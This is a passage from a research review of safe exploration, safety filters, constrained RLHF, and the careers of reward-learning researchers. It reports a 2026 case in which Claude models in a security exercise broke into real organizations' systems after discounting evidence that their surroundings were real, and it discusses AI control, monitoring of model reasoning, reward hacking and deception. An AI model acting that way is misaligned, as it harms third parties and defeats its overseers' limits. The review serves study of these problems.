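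Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 29 degrees. It has measured the slope where it stands as between 20 and 24 degrees, and it assumes that slopes here change by at most 2 degrees per metre. A spot 2 metres away can't be steeper than 28 degrees, so the rover may go there. A spot 3 metres away might be 30 degrees, so the rover has to measure again from closer by. These limits are wrong if the slope changes faster than assumed, as it would at a cliff edge.

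Gaussian processes are also slow, because the time they need grows with the cube of the number of measurements. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, replaced the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update however many measurements there are. They compared it with a 2020 Gaussian-process method in simulation, on a 40 × 40 grid of real Martian terrain where about a sixth of the squares were too steep for the rover.

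| | New method | Gaussian-process baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Time to explore | 0.79 seconds | 10.73 seconds |
| Average reward afterwards | 0.981 | 0.567 |

The gain in speed is convincing. A difference of one violation is weak evidence that the new method is safer, especially as the baseline's safety depends on settings that Murali and colleagues had to choose. They also report that their method certified 1,979 states as safe and the baseline 674, but 1,979 can't be a count of grid squares, because the grid has only 1,600.

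### A cautious policy to fall back on

Checking every state works on a grid but not for a car with continuous speeds and steering angles. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start instead from a policy that is clumsy but safe, which they get from a simulator or from old data. Their algorithm, SOOPER, lets a bolder policy drive and switches to the cautious one when necessary. At each step $t$, the bolder policy may act only if

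$$\text{cost so far} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t, a_t) < d$$

where $Q$ is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking this action and then leaving the rest of the trip to the cautious policy. If the limit is 10, the car has already used up 4, and the discounted estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the action goes ahead. If the estimate is 7, the cautious policy takes over.

The estimate comes from several neural networks trained to predict how the car moves. Where their predictions disagree, SOOPER assumes a higher cost. The bolder policy practices risky driving inside the model these networks form. A simulated run ends as soon as the cautious policy would have to step in, and the bolder policy then receives only the reward the cautious one could expect from that point. It can do better only by finding a faster route that is safe enough to finish without the cautious policy stepping in.

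Wendl and colleagues, all at ETH Zurich, compared SOOPER with three other methods on five simulated tasks. One, SAILR, also intervenes with a backup policy. The other two are standard ways to solve a CMDP and don't guarantee safety during learning. All four methods started from the same cautious policy, and the researchers ran each experiment with five random seeds. In all five tasks, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning and earned at least as much reward as any other method that did so.

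Wendl and colleagues then trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres. The controller acted 60 times a second, with delays in both the steering and the motion-capture system that tracked the car. Over five repetitions, the car's measured cost stayed within the limit throughout, and by the end it earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy. This is good evidence that the method works outside a simulator. But the main hardware test didn't include a competing algorithm, and they report accumulated costs rather than the number of collisions.

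Vignola and colleagues, an overlapping group at ETH Zurich, ran a similar test in which the cost was the kinetic energy the car lost when it hit an obstacle, so a gentle bump could fall within the limit. Their method samples many plausible models of the car and accepts a policy only if it meets the limit in every one. In two simulated balancing tasks with five seeds, the method never exceeded the limit, while a version that used only the average prediction exceeded it in both. On the real car, with three seeds, the average-only version again accumulated higher costs during training.

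Both methods require some prior knowledge. Vignola and colleagues point out that nobody can certify any policy as safe without assumptions about the unknown dynamics. Both methods also train in short episodes, after which the car has to return to the start, and both groups name learning without such resets as an open problem.

### Safety filters

A safety filter checks each action just before the robot carries it out and changes any that could lead to disaster. The actions can come from any policy, including a neural network that nobody understands or a human driver. *Safety with Agency* (2025) applies such a filter to motor racing, adjusting the driver's actions as little as possible.

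The basic problem of this kind of control, as *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes it, is that an action can break no rule and still lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. Suppose the coffee robot is rolling towards the stairs at 1 metre per second and can slow by at most 1 metre per second each second. It needs half a metre to stop. At 60 centimetres from the edge it can still stop in time, but at 40 it can't, even though it is still on the landing.

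Reachability methods work out which states are past saving. If $h(s)$ is above zero exactly when state $s$ is unsafe, they calculate

$$V(s) = \min_{\pi} \max_{t \geq 0} h(s_t)$$

which is the worst moment the robot will go through if it does everything right from now on. If $V(s)$ is zero or less, it can stay safe. The formula takes a maximum over time where a CMDP takes a sum. As Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, explain, good moments can make up for bad ones in a sum, so a limit on the sum doesn't keep every state safe. The difficulty is that computing $V$ exactly soon becomes impractical as robots gain joints.

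Control barrier functions are a cheaper option. The designer writes a function $b$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the boundary, such as the distance to the stairs, and the filter enforces

$$\frac{db}{dt} \geq -\alpha\, b$$

The robot's maximum allowed speed towards the stairs falls as it gets closer. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, it may approach at up to 2 metres per second from 2 metres away, but only half a metre per second from half a metre away. The filter selects the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so it doesn't change actions that are already permitted.

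This rule is flawed because at 3 metres it allows 3 metres per second, and a robot with the brakes described above would need 4.5 metres to stop. A valid barrier function has to take the brakes into account, and finding one for a complicated machine is hard. Filters can also be too restrictive. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that their earlier safety layer slowed a robot near a boundary even when it was moving away. They changed the layer to act only on movement towards the boundary, and the robots learned faster in simulation.

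Another approach is to learn the filter. *FAITH* (2026), by Zhang, Singh and colleagues at MIT and Amazon, trained one network to estimate how bad the worst moment after each action would be, and another to correct actions using those estimates. A third network, the task policy, learned only from the task reward but practised with the filter on. If no safe action exists, the filter chooses the one with the least predicted harm.

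They tested this on a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk without any part of its body entering a protected area, such as the space around a person. In a harder version, the robot was pushed at the start. The barrier filters used a simplified model of the robot. The counts below are calculated from the percentages Zhang and colleagues give for 4,096 runs of each test.

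| | Walking: runs with a violation | Walking: average reward | Pushed: runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 804 | 2,428 | 3,214 |
| Barrier filter, strictest setting | 2 | 2,094 | 634 |
| Barrier filter, $\alpha = 1$ | 12 | 2,362 | 878 |
| FAITH | 2 | 2,365 | 596 |

The robot with FAITH learned to respond to a hard push by giving up its balance and falling away from the protected area. Falling didn't count as a violation, since the aim was to protect people. FAITH had a modest advantage over a well-tuned barrier filter. Part of that advantage may come from training the policy with the filter, because the barrier filters corrected a policy that had trained without them. In a simpler test, FAITH itself earned less reward when its policy hadn't trained with the filter.

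FAITH also differs from SOOPER in aiming for safe behaviour after training rather than safe exploration, since its networks learned from simulated runs that included violations. Zhang and colleagues showed it working on a real G1, with boxes in place of a person, but collected no statistics on the robot. They say that learning errors leave the controller without a formal guarantee.

A safety filter that only prevents failure can also keep a robot from completing its task. In *Winning a Won Game* (2026), a four-legged robot had to jump a 25-centimetre gap. In 1,000 simulated attempts, it rarely got across with this kind of filter. It succeeded far more often with a filter that also required it to reach the far side and stay safe there, and that filter worked on the real robot too.

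### Whether the field retreated

One account is that this research retreated into robotics and control once language models came to dominate AI. A rival account is that it was always based in those fields, and all that changed was that the AI safety audience stopped following it.

The places where the work appears don't suggest a general retreat from machine-learning conferences. SOOPER appeared in 2026 at ICLR, and the same group had related papers in 2025 at ICLR and NeurIPS, both leading machine-learning conferences. Work on filters appears more often at robotics conferences, but the recent work that Zhang and colleagues cite comes from both kinds. According to Magliano and colleagues, machine-learning researchers mostly study limits on total cost, which hold only once training has converged, while researchers in robotics and control work on safety at every step because they are closer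 to real applications. On that description, safe exploration in the strict sense belongs mainly to robotics and control.

Safe exploration research belonged to robotics and control before ChatGPT too. Brunke and colleagues had already written their review of safe learning in robotics. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), an introduction to safety filters, has an author from the US Air Force Research Laboratory who worked on automatic collision avoidance there from 2011 to 2014. Andreas Krause of ETH Zurich co-wrote the 2016 paper on Gaussian processes and both of the 2026 race-car papers. The stated purpose hasn't changed much. In 2017 Achiam and colleagues gave the example of a factory robot arm that might hurt people working nearby, and in 2026 Zhang and colleagues had a humanoid fall away from a bystander.

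Funding for this research comes mostly from public research funds, universities and industry. The Hasler Foundation and the ETH AI Center funded SOOPER. Vignola and colleagues also had support from the Swiss National Science Foundation, Magliano and colleagues from the European Union, and Murali and colleagues from Finnish funds. *Shield-Loco* (2026), about a filter for walking robots, credits Siemens, a Google grant and a laboratory run jointly by Huawei and the Technical University of Munich. None of these acknowledgements mentions a funder devoted to AI safety.

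But some of the AI safety audience stayed. In February 2023, three months after ChatGPT's release, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) published *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research proposals on safe learning systems. NSF announced $10.9 million for the programme, and Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant towards it as part of its work on risks from advanced AI. A robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania took part in two of the first projects, one of them on safe reinforcement learning, according to Mallon (2023) in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*. The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

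The researchers have also kept their ties to AI safety. Wendl et al. and Vignola et al. both cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 paper that put safe exploration on the AI safety agenda. Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still a standard test, and all three of the ETH Zurich and MIT projects used it. Some of the theory behind training a policy together with its filter appeared in 2026 at the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.

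The rival account is therefore closer to the truth, although "left" is too strong. A firm answer would need a count of papers by year and venue, not just these examples. The examples do show that the field kept its original definitions and much of its purpose, while most of reward learning did not keep as much.

It is less clear how much robot builders need the theory. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simple geometric rules to keep a real robot safe during training, and argues that constrained MDPs and protective filters often require complicated hardware. But *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) uses a barrier filter, with constraints from the robot's own camera, to limit what a remotely operated humanoid can do around electrical equipment. Some control researchers also want to use filters outside robotics.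 *Human-AI Safety* imagines a chatbot whose filter changes its cooking advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

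## Safety constraints carried over to language models

Research on safe exploration stayed mostly in robotics, but researchers applied some of its mathematics to language models within a year of ChatGPT's release. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) treated the harmfulness of a chatbot's replies as a quantity to keep below a limit, as in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Their method comes directly from the earlier research; they cite Altman's 1999 book and use Lagrange multipliers in the same way as the robotics work. Later researchers applied safety filters from control theory to language models.

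### Helpfulness as reward, harm as cost

If someone asks a chatbot how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is the more helpful reply and a refusal is the safer one. Ordinary RLHF makes raters mix these judgements into one ranking. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, had crowdworkers make them separately:

1. Check each reply against 14 categories of harm, and label it safe only if it poses no risk in any of them.
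2. Rank the replies to a prompt by helpfulness.
3. Rank them again by harmlessness.

Raters agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% when they gave one overall ranking. Separating the ratings also removes one kind of hidden context, because each model learns from a single standard.

The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety labels train a second network, the cost model. The labels set the zero point of the cost scale, which rankings alone cannot determine. Harmful replies should score above zero and safe ones below.

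Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to have a cost of at most zero. Because reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this for all possible replies, they limited the average instead:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \leq 0$$

A limit on average cost is a weak guarantee, and negative costs make it weaker. With $d = 3$, the average cost must be −3 or lower. A chatbot can meet this limit even if 10% of its replies cost 6, as long as the other 90% cost −4. Collision costs are never negative, so a robot's safe trips can't cancel out the cost of a collision.

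### One update of the price

Here $\lambda$ is the price of harm, as in the robotics work, and $\kappa$ is the strength of RLHF's usual KL penalty. Apart from that penalty, training maximizes

$$\frac{R - \lambda C}{1 + \lambda}$$

and repeatedly adjusts the price, using a moving average $\bar{C}$ of recent costs:

$$\ln \lambda_{\text{new}} = \ln \lambda + \alpha \lambda (\bar{C} + d)$$

In the second of three rounds of training, $\lambda$ started at 0.5, with $\alpha = 0.04$ and $d = 3$. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit of −3. Then $\ln\lambda$ increases by 0.04 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.04, and $\lambda$ rises to 0.52.

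In a made-up example, the chatbot can give a full answer, with a reward of 3.1 and a cost of 2, or refuse, with a reward of 0 and a cost of −4. Leaving out the common factor, the old weight on cost of 0.5 gives the full answer a score of 3.1 − 0.5 × 2 = 2.1 and the refusal a score of 0.5 × 4 = 2. Raising the weight to 0.52 changes the scores to 2.06 and 2.08, so the refusal now scores higher. If the average cost then drops to −5, the next update returns the weight to about 0.50, and the full answer scores higher again.

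Three rounds of this training cut the share of harmful replies from 53.08% to 2.45% on the researchers' own test prompts. The high starting rate made the original model, Alpaca-7B, an easy baseline. Human raters also found the final model more helpful by 364 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons.

To test whether adjusting the penalty weight during training helps, Dai and colleagues compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. The highest and lowest weights sacrificed either helpfulness or harmlessness to the other, and even weights of 1 and 2 gave worse results than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4. The experiments used only single-turn conversations, so they did not include the costs that accumulate over time in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP).

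### Cheaper training and stronger guarantees

Adjusting the price during training is expensive and often unstable. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) therefore splits the job into two ordinary alignment runs. For a fixed price, the best policy is the usual optimum under the KL penalty, with an extra factor for harm:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\kappa}\right) \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda\, C(x,y)}{\kappa}\right)$$

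If helpfulness multiplies a reply's weight by 4 and harm divides it by 20, the reply ends up with a fifth of its original weight, whichever adjustment is applied first. Developers can therefore train for helpfulness and safety in either order. In practice, neither training run reaches its exact optimum, so the order may still matter somewhat.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) showed in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* how to calculate the Lagrange multiplier on the safety constraint before any training. The formula above gives how the best policy for each multiplier would reweight the starting model's replies, so it is enough to sample some replies, score them and find the multiplier at which the reweighted average meets the limit.

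Suppose the starting model is equally likely to answer fully (reward 2, cost 1) or refuse (reward 0, cost −1), and $\kappa = 1$. With no penalty on cost, the tuned model would answer 88% of the time, for an average cost of 0.76. To bring the average down to −0.5, it must answer only 25% of the time, which requires a penalty of 1.55 per unit of cost. The developers then train the model once, with that penalty. The calculation's accuracy depends on the sample of replies from the starting model, however. Huang and colleagues illustrate it with 128 replies, which would almost certainly miss a reply that the starting model gives once in a million times.

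Other successors strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not formally guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and replaces the limit on average cost with one that must hold with high probability. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), another method constrains the distribution of costs, not just their average. The 2026 paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trades off reward against cost while the model generates text.

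All these limits apply to scores from a learned cost model. In Safe RLHF, this model classified between 85% and 96% of test replies correctly, depending on the round. So a guarantee about its scores can hold even when people receive harmful replies that it scored as safe.

### Robots that follow written instructions

The constrained method soon returned to robotics through vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a robot's movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), by a group that included several of the Safe RLHF researchers, trained such a model in simulated houses. It counted 1 point against the robot for moving an unrelated object, 2 for moving several at once, and 1 for a collision that could damage the robot. It too began with a limit on the points in every run, then relaxed this to a limit on the average across runs.

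The table gives results for finding a named object somewhere in the house. FLaRe is an earlier method that trains the same kind of model for the task alone.

| Training | Success rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| FLaRe | 82.2% | 12.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0% | 4.8 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5% | 1.9 |

Across three kinds of task, SafeVLA reduced safety costs by 83.58% and raised the success rate by 3.85% compared with FLaRe. FLaRe does not account for safety, so the baseline with a fixed penalty is a fairer comparison, and SafeVLA outperforms that baseline too.

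*VLSA* (2025) objects that this kind of training makes safety a soft objective, and argues for explicit constraints while the robot is running. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) keeps the safety mechanism in training but replaces the penalty with a learned estimate of the reachability value that some safety filters use. Training optimizes only for the task where the estimate indicates that the robot can still stay safe, and only for getting back to safety elsewhere.

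A vision-language model supplied the safety scores by answering set questions about each camera image, such as how close the nearest obstacle was. In five simulated environments, the share of runs that reached the goal without a single violation was 13 percentage points higher than with SafeVLA, on average. Costs were 21% to 74% lower. (The 57% average reduction in the abstract is higher than the paper's own results imply. They give about 47%, or 55% with all costs pooled.)

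When Tayal and Nambi used the same learned estimate as an ordinary penalty on one navigation task, success fell from 54% to 33%, which is good evidence that the separation matters. But the best success rate in any environment was 68%, so the robots still failed or broke a safety rule in about a third of runs or more.

### Conversation as a system to keep safe

Safe RLHF judges replies one at a time, but a harmless reply can lead to harm later. In *Human-AI Safety*, Andrea Bajcsy of Carnegie Mellon and Jaime Fisac of Princeton give a microwave example in which a chatbot tells a child to take a bowl, and she takes a metal one. They argue that designers should treat a conversation like a car in traffic, as a system that changes step by step and has to stay out of states from which harm is unavoidable. They would put what people merely prefer in the objective, and what people need, such as not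 being injured or ruined, in constraints that must always hold.

| | Robot near the stairs | Chatbot and child | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Position and speed | The kitchen and the child's beliefs, as encoded in the model's internal state | The cart, as described in the page's text |
| Action | Brake or accelerate | Next message | Remove an item |
| Dynamics | Physics | How the child responds, and what happens next | How the site updates the cart |
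| Unsafe set | Falling down the stairs | The child gets hurt | Cart total above the budget |

Bajcsy and Fisac's safety filter has a fallback policy designed only for safety, a monitor that predicts whether the fallback could still prevent harm after a proposed action, and a rule for switching between policies. Since nobody knows what the user will do, the monitor assumes the worst behaviour within a range set by the designers. They might, for instance, assume that users won't knowingly hurt themselves.

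If the monitor rates the starting state as safe, the filtered system provably never enters the unsafe set, whatever the underlying model proposes. But this set contains only what the AI can detect as harm, and a chatbot may not detect that a remark has hurt someone. The proof also assumes that the monitor is accurate and that the user's behavior stays within a given range. Engineers can check a robot's braking distance against physics, but for a conversation they would have to learn most of what the proof relies on from data, so a filter with the same design would no longer guarantee safety.

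### Recovery instead of refusal

*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) introduced a safety filter for language-model agents, with Bajcsy and Fisac as joint advisers. Most existing guardrails block outputs that look dangerous, but refusing to act can also be dangerous, as when a self-driving car approaching an obstacle refuses to steer. The paper's guardrail, ReGuard, is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters that reads a description of the situation. It learns from simulated outcomes to recognize when an agent is heading for trouble and to choose a safer action.

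In a driving simulation described entirely in text, ReGuard alone reached the goal safely in 77.3% of runs. The best alternative without privileged information did so in 44.4%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in 39.5%. A controller that could see the true state did so in 85.2%.

ReGuard also had a higher success rate than the alternatives when it only stepped in to correct other models. A guardrail trained to recognize an immediate crash had fewer failures, but only because it stopped the simulation, which a real car can't do. Adding a good recovery policy to this guardrail barely helped, because its alarm often came too late for recovery. ReGuard learns detection and recovery together, so it can step in while recovery is still possible.

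The loss of certainty is visible in ReGuard's results, where the monitor flagged only 56% of the actions from which recovery then failed. The monitor overestimated what ReGuard could recover from, whereas a safety device should err toward caution.

The other tests were less demanding or more artificial. A shopping agent had to bring a cart's total under $50 before checkout by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, and so did GPT-4o without safety training for the task. In another test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver and raised the success rate from 44.9% to 64.2%, but the researchers had given it the correct steering direction, so it only had to persuade the driver to follow it. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a simulator that reliably reports harm, which many agent tasks lack, and that each guardrail enforces one fixed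 definition of safety.

### Exploration without a sealed environment

A chatbot's harmful replies during training do no physical damage. Safe RLHF depends on this, since the researchers provoked such replies to learn from them. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) notes that a robot's unsafe exploration does have physical consequences. *SafeDojo* (2026) tries to reduce this danger by training robot models on costs that a video model predicts.

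Agents with tools produce text, but that text can run commands on other people's computers. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a review of 141,006 test runs had found three incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organizations. The models were doing security exercises in which they had to find information hidden on another machine. They were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic later disclosed a fourth incident, and in September it judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The evaluator METR is to investigate independently.

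Several assumptions of safe exploration failed at once. An exploring rover starts in a region that people know to be safe, but here people were wrong about the region. The rover also lets new measurements override its expectations, whereas these models gave too much weight to what their instructions said. There was also no cautious policy to take over, because the testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards that come with released models. According to a company statement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*, only the most recent model recognized that its target was real and stopped unprompted. Anthropic warned against concluding much from three isolated cases.

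A sealed environment would not have prevented every incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from one that the UK AI Security Institute reported on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. That test needed limits on what the model could do online, which is closer to what a safety filter does.

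The term "safe exploration" fits what the developers were doing better than what the models were doing. It refers to learning by trial, and the developers were running dangerous trials to learn what their models could do, relying on a boundary they hadn't checked well enough. The models were being tested on abilities they already had.

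## Where the researchers and their groups went

Most of the university groups behind this research still work on it in some form, but many of the people they trained have moved to AI companies and nonprofits. Most of those who moved now test and monitor language models instead. They use reward learning mainly for its account of what goes wrong when training rewards the wrong thing.

### The university groups

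The table sorts ten groups by whether they kept their old agenda, adapted it to language models or dropped it, based on one recent paper from each. One paper is weak evidence about a whole group, and several of these groups do more than one kind of work.

| Group leader | Recent paper | Agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Stuart Russell, Berkeley (CHAI) | *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) | Kept |
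| Anca Dragan, Berkeley (CHAI) | *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) | Partly recast |
| Alessandro Abate, Oxford | *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) | Kept |
| David Krueger, Montreal | The same paper | Kept, among other interests |
| Scott Niekum, Massachusetts Amherst | *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) | Kept |
| Andreas Krause, ETH Zurich | *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) | Kept |
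| Jaime Fisac, Princeton | *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) | Kept, partly recast |
| Andrea Bajcsy, Carnegie Mellon | *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) | Recast |
| Mihaela van der Schaar, Cambridge | *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) | Recast |
| Yaodong Yang, Peking University | *SafeVLA* (2025) | Recast |

Russell's group is the one that most clearly kept its agenda. Its choice of students is better evidence of this than its papers, because a doctoral student commits to a subject for years. As of September 2026, CHAI's list of members, *Our People*, includes three students who arrived in 2024 or 2025 to work on the old problems. Mark Bedaywi's interests include inverse reinforcement learning and assistance games, Michelle Li's include human-AI collaboration and assistance, and Karim Abdel Sadek wants better ways to learn human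 preferences. Other students who came after ChatGPT chose reinforcement learning theory or interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network.

Some of the evidence applies to both Abate and Krueger because they wrote a paper together with Joar Skalse and others. Skalse contributed a great deal to Oxford's work on reward-learning theory, which may slow now that he has finished his doctorate. Krueger still puts reward modelling and "reward gaming" at the top of his interests, but he also works on AI policy and on how neural networks generalize. His overall aim is to reduce the risk of human extinction.

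The groups that changed their research agenda kept the same mathematics but applied it to new problems. Bajcsy adapted the safety filter from robots to agents that act through text. Yang's group applied the constrained Markov decision process to chatbots, then to robots again. Fisac belongs in both categories because he also jointly advised the work on Bajcsy's guardrail for language-model agents. Dragan, who co-wrote *AssistanceZero*, belongs in both as well.

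Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Dorsa Sadigh at Stanford are harder to classify. *Distributional Preference Learning*, which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote, applied the old theory to language-model reward models, but it dates from 2023. Sadigh works on safe and adaptive human-robot interaction. Erdem Bıyık finished his doctorate with her in 2022, spent a year at Berkeley, and now has his own post at the University of Southern California, where he works on robots that ask people for various kinds of feedback. So Sadigh's branch of reward learning seems to have stayed in robotics, as safe exploration did.

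None of these groups clearly dropped the agenda, partly because a group that stopped publishing on reward learning in 2021 is much less likely to be on the list.

### Thirteen careers and a longer list

CHAI lists 15 former doctoral students among its alumni. Three became professors (Hadfield-Menell, Sadigh and Fisac), five went to Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, five went to nonprofits, and two went to other companies. The three professors had all finished by 2020, while all seven who left Berkeley in 2022 or later went to companies or nonprofits.

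This probably exaggerates the change, because the alumni section is incomplete and omits Bajcsy, among others. Russell reported that four CHAI students finished in the year to April 2023. Two stayed in universities, Bajcsy as a professor at Carnegie Mellon and Paria Rashidinejad as a postdoc at Berkeley. Michael Dennis went to DeepMind, and Adam Gleave went to FAR.AI, a new AI safety research organization that he founded.

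The next table shows where eleven people from these research programmes went. The sample is selective and favours well-known people who moved, so it does not measure how many people moved overall. The last column gives the date of the latest evidence for each person's post.

| Researcher | University work | Later post | Evidence from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anca Dragan | Berkeley professor; reward learning, assistance games | Director of AI safety and alignment, Google DeepMind | July 2026 |
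| Rohin Shah | Berkeley, 2014–2020; learning to assist people | Head of AGI safety and alignment team, Google DeepMind | July 2026 |
| Scott Emmons | Berkeley; hidden information in RLHF and assistance games | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | September 2026 |
| Michael Dennis | Berkeley, 2016–2023; automatic design of training environments | Researcher, Google DeepMind | September 2026 |
| Alex Turner | Side effects; CHAI fellow, 2022–2023 | Google DeepMind, until 2026 | July 2026 |
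| Micah Carroll | Berkeley, from 2020; people whose preferences change | OpenAI safety team | Undated |
| Sam Toyer | Berkeley, 2018–2024; inferring owners' preferences | OpenAI model safety team | September 2026 |
| Smitha Milli | Berkeley, 2017–2022; learning objectives from many signals | Research scientist, Meta | September 2026 |
| Lawrence Chan | Berkeley; assisting people who are still learning | METR, since January 2023 | September 2026 |
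| Adam Gleave | Berkeley, 2017–2023; comparing reward functions | Founder, FAR.AI | September 2026 |
| Tomek Korbak | Sussex; RLHF | OpenAI, until October 2026 | October 2026 |

(AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

The entries for Dragan and Shah rest on FAR.AI's profiles *Anca Dragan* and *Rohin Shah*. Dragan hasn't given up her professorship. According to her biography in Underline's *Anca Dragan*, she is on leave from Berkeley. Carroll is on leave from his doctorate there, as MATS's *Micah Carroll* reports. (MATS is a training programme in which established researchers supervise newcomers to AI safety.)

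The September entries come from CHAI's list, which is updated late. It still listed Turner at Google DeepMind and Carroll as a current student. It also listed as students Erik Jenner, who worked on distances between reward functions, and Cassidy Laidlaw, the first author of *AssistanceZero*. These two bring the total to thirteen people, but their entries may also be out of date.

### Why they moved

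Shah makes the most explicit case for working at a company. In a December 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that company safety teams probably have the most influence on the technical work that actually gets done to make AI systems safe. He was trying to recruit people at the time. He left Berkeley in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so his argument is a better explanation of why he has stayed in industry than of why he left the university.

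The research suggests that access to models and computing power matters, though nobody in the sample names it as a personal motive. Apollo Research and OpenAI's experiments on reward-seeking needed versions of o3 from several stages of one training run, which only OpenAI could provide. University experiments on training language models have mostly used open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Researchers don't always need a job at the company to do this work, since Apollo is a separate organization, and open models with published intermediate versions, such as Olmo 3, allow some of it to be done anywhere.

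The evidence on pay is weaker. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (July 2026), Turner writes that people who leave one top AI lab usually go to another and collect a huge bonus. He also imagines Google offering senior employees $15 million each to stay. These are his impressions, and they concern moves between companies, not out of universities. Turner turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he wrote the essay. Pay must have mattered to some others, though few people would say so in public. It explains the moves to nonprofits less well.

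Researchers' loss of confidence in the old formalisms is much better documented. Chan and Shah have explained their doubts about assistance games, and Turner has explained his about impact measures. At least two researchers also changed subject before they changed employer. Turner was already studying how networks form values when he was a fellow at CHAI, and Chan worked on adversarial training and interpretability at Redwood Research before he joined METR to evaluate language models.

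Some of these people had entered the field to make AI safe rather than to work on reward learning in particular, which probably made it easier to change subject. Shah began his doctorate in program synthesis, the automatic writing of code, and joined CHAI in his fourth year because he had become convinced that building safe AI was important. Someone with that motive would have good reason to drop reward learning for a better way to help. I think this motive best explains the change of subject, while influence and access better explain the choice of employer.

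Dragan's case fits this pattern less well. In an undated statement from her time at Berkeley, published in the Future of Life Institute's *Anca Dragan*, she was highly sceptical that current progress would lead to "general AI" anytime soon. She worried instead about the side effects of capable but narrow systems. She now leads safety work at a company that is trying to build general AI, and she doesn't explain what changed in any of the statements cited here.

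### What they did afterwards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is the clearest record of the work at Google DeepMind. The publication database dblp lists 30 authors, including Shah, Turner, Emmons, Dragan and Victoria Krakovna, who developed relative reachability at DeepMind. So the researchers who wrote a good part of the earlier literature on assistance and side effects now work at one company.

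The methods are different, however. Shah told 80,000 Hours that in the medium term his team will probably point to AI control when arguing that Gemini, Google's language model, is safe. AI control, developed at Redwood Research, is an approach to getting useful work from a model safely even if the model might be working against its users, for example by having a trusted model check its output. When the interviewer asked which outside research had helped Google DeepMind most, Shah named AI control first, then a method for forecasting benchmark scores and a series of papers on monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they answer, none of which is about learning a reward from people.

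Reward hacking affects how Shah thinks about risk. He thinks developers are quite likely to reward deception by accident, but he doesn't share the common view that this should be expected to produce an AI that schemes for power. He expects training episodes to last a week or a month at most, so a model would naturally learn whatever shortcuts raise its score by the end of an episode. A plan to take over the world would need goals that reach much further ahead. He doesn't rule out that short-term cheating could generalize into long-term scheming, but he doesn't think it should be the default prediction.

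Carroll's old and new subjects are more closely related. At Berkeley, according to his website, he studied people whose preferences, values and beliefs change as they interact with an AI system, and he modeled them with a version of the Markov decision process that allows for such changes. A system rewarded for pleasing someone may learn to change what pleases that person. He also studied how manipulation can emerge from reinforcement learning. At OpenAI he works on deception, on how to supervise AI systems whose work is hard for people to check, and on how far overseers can monitor a model's reasoning. These are recognizably the same concerns, although it isn't clear that he still uses the same formal models.

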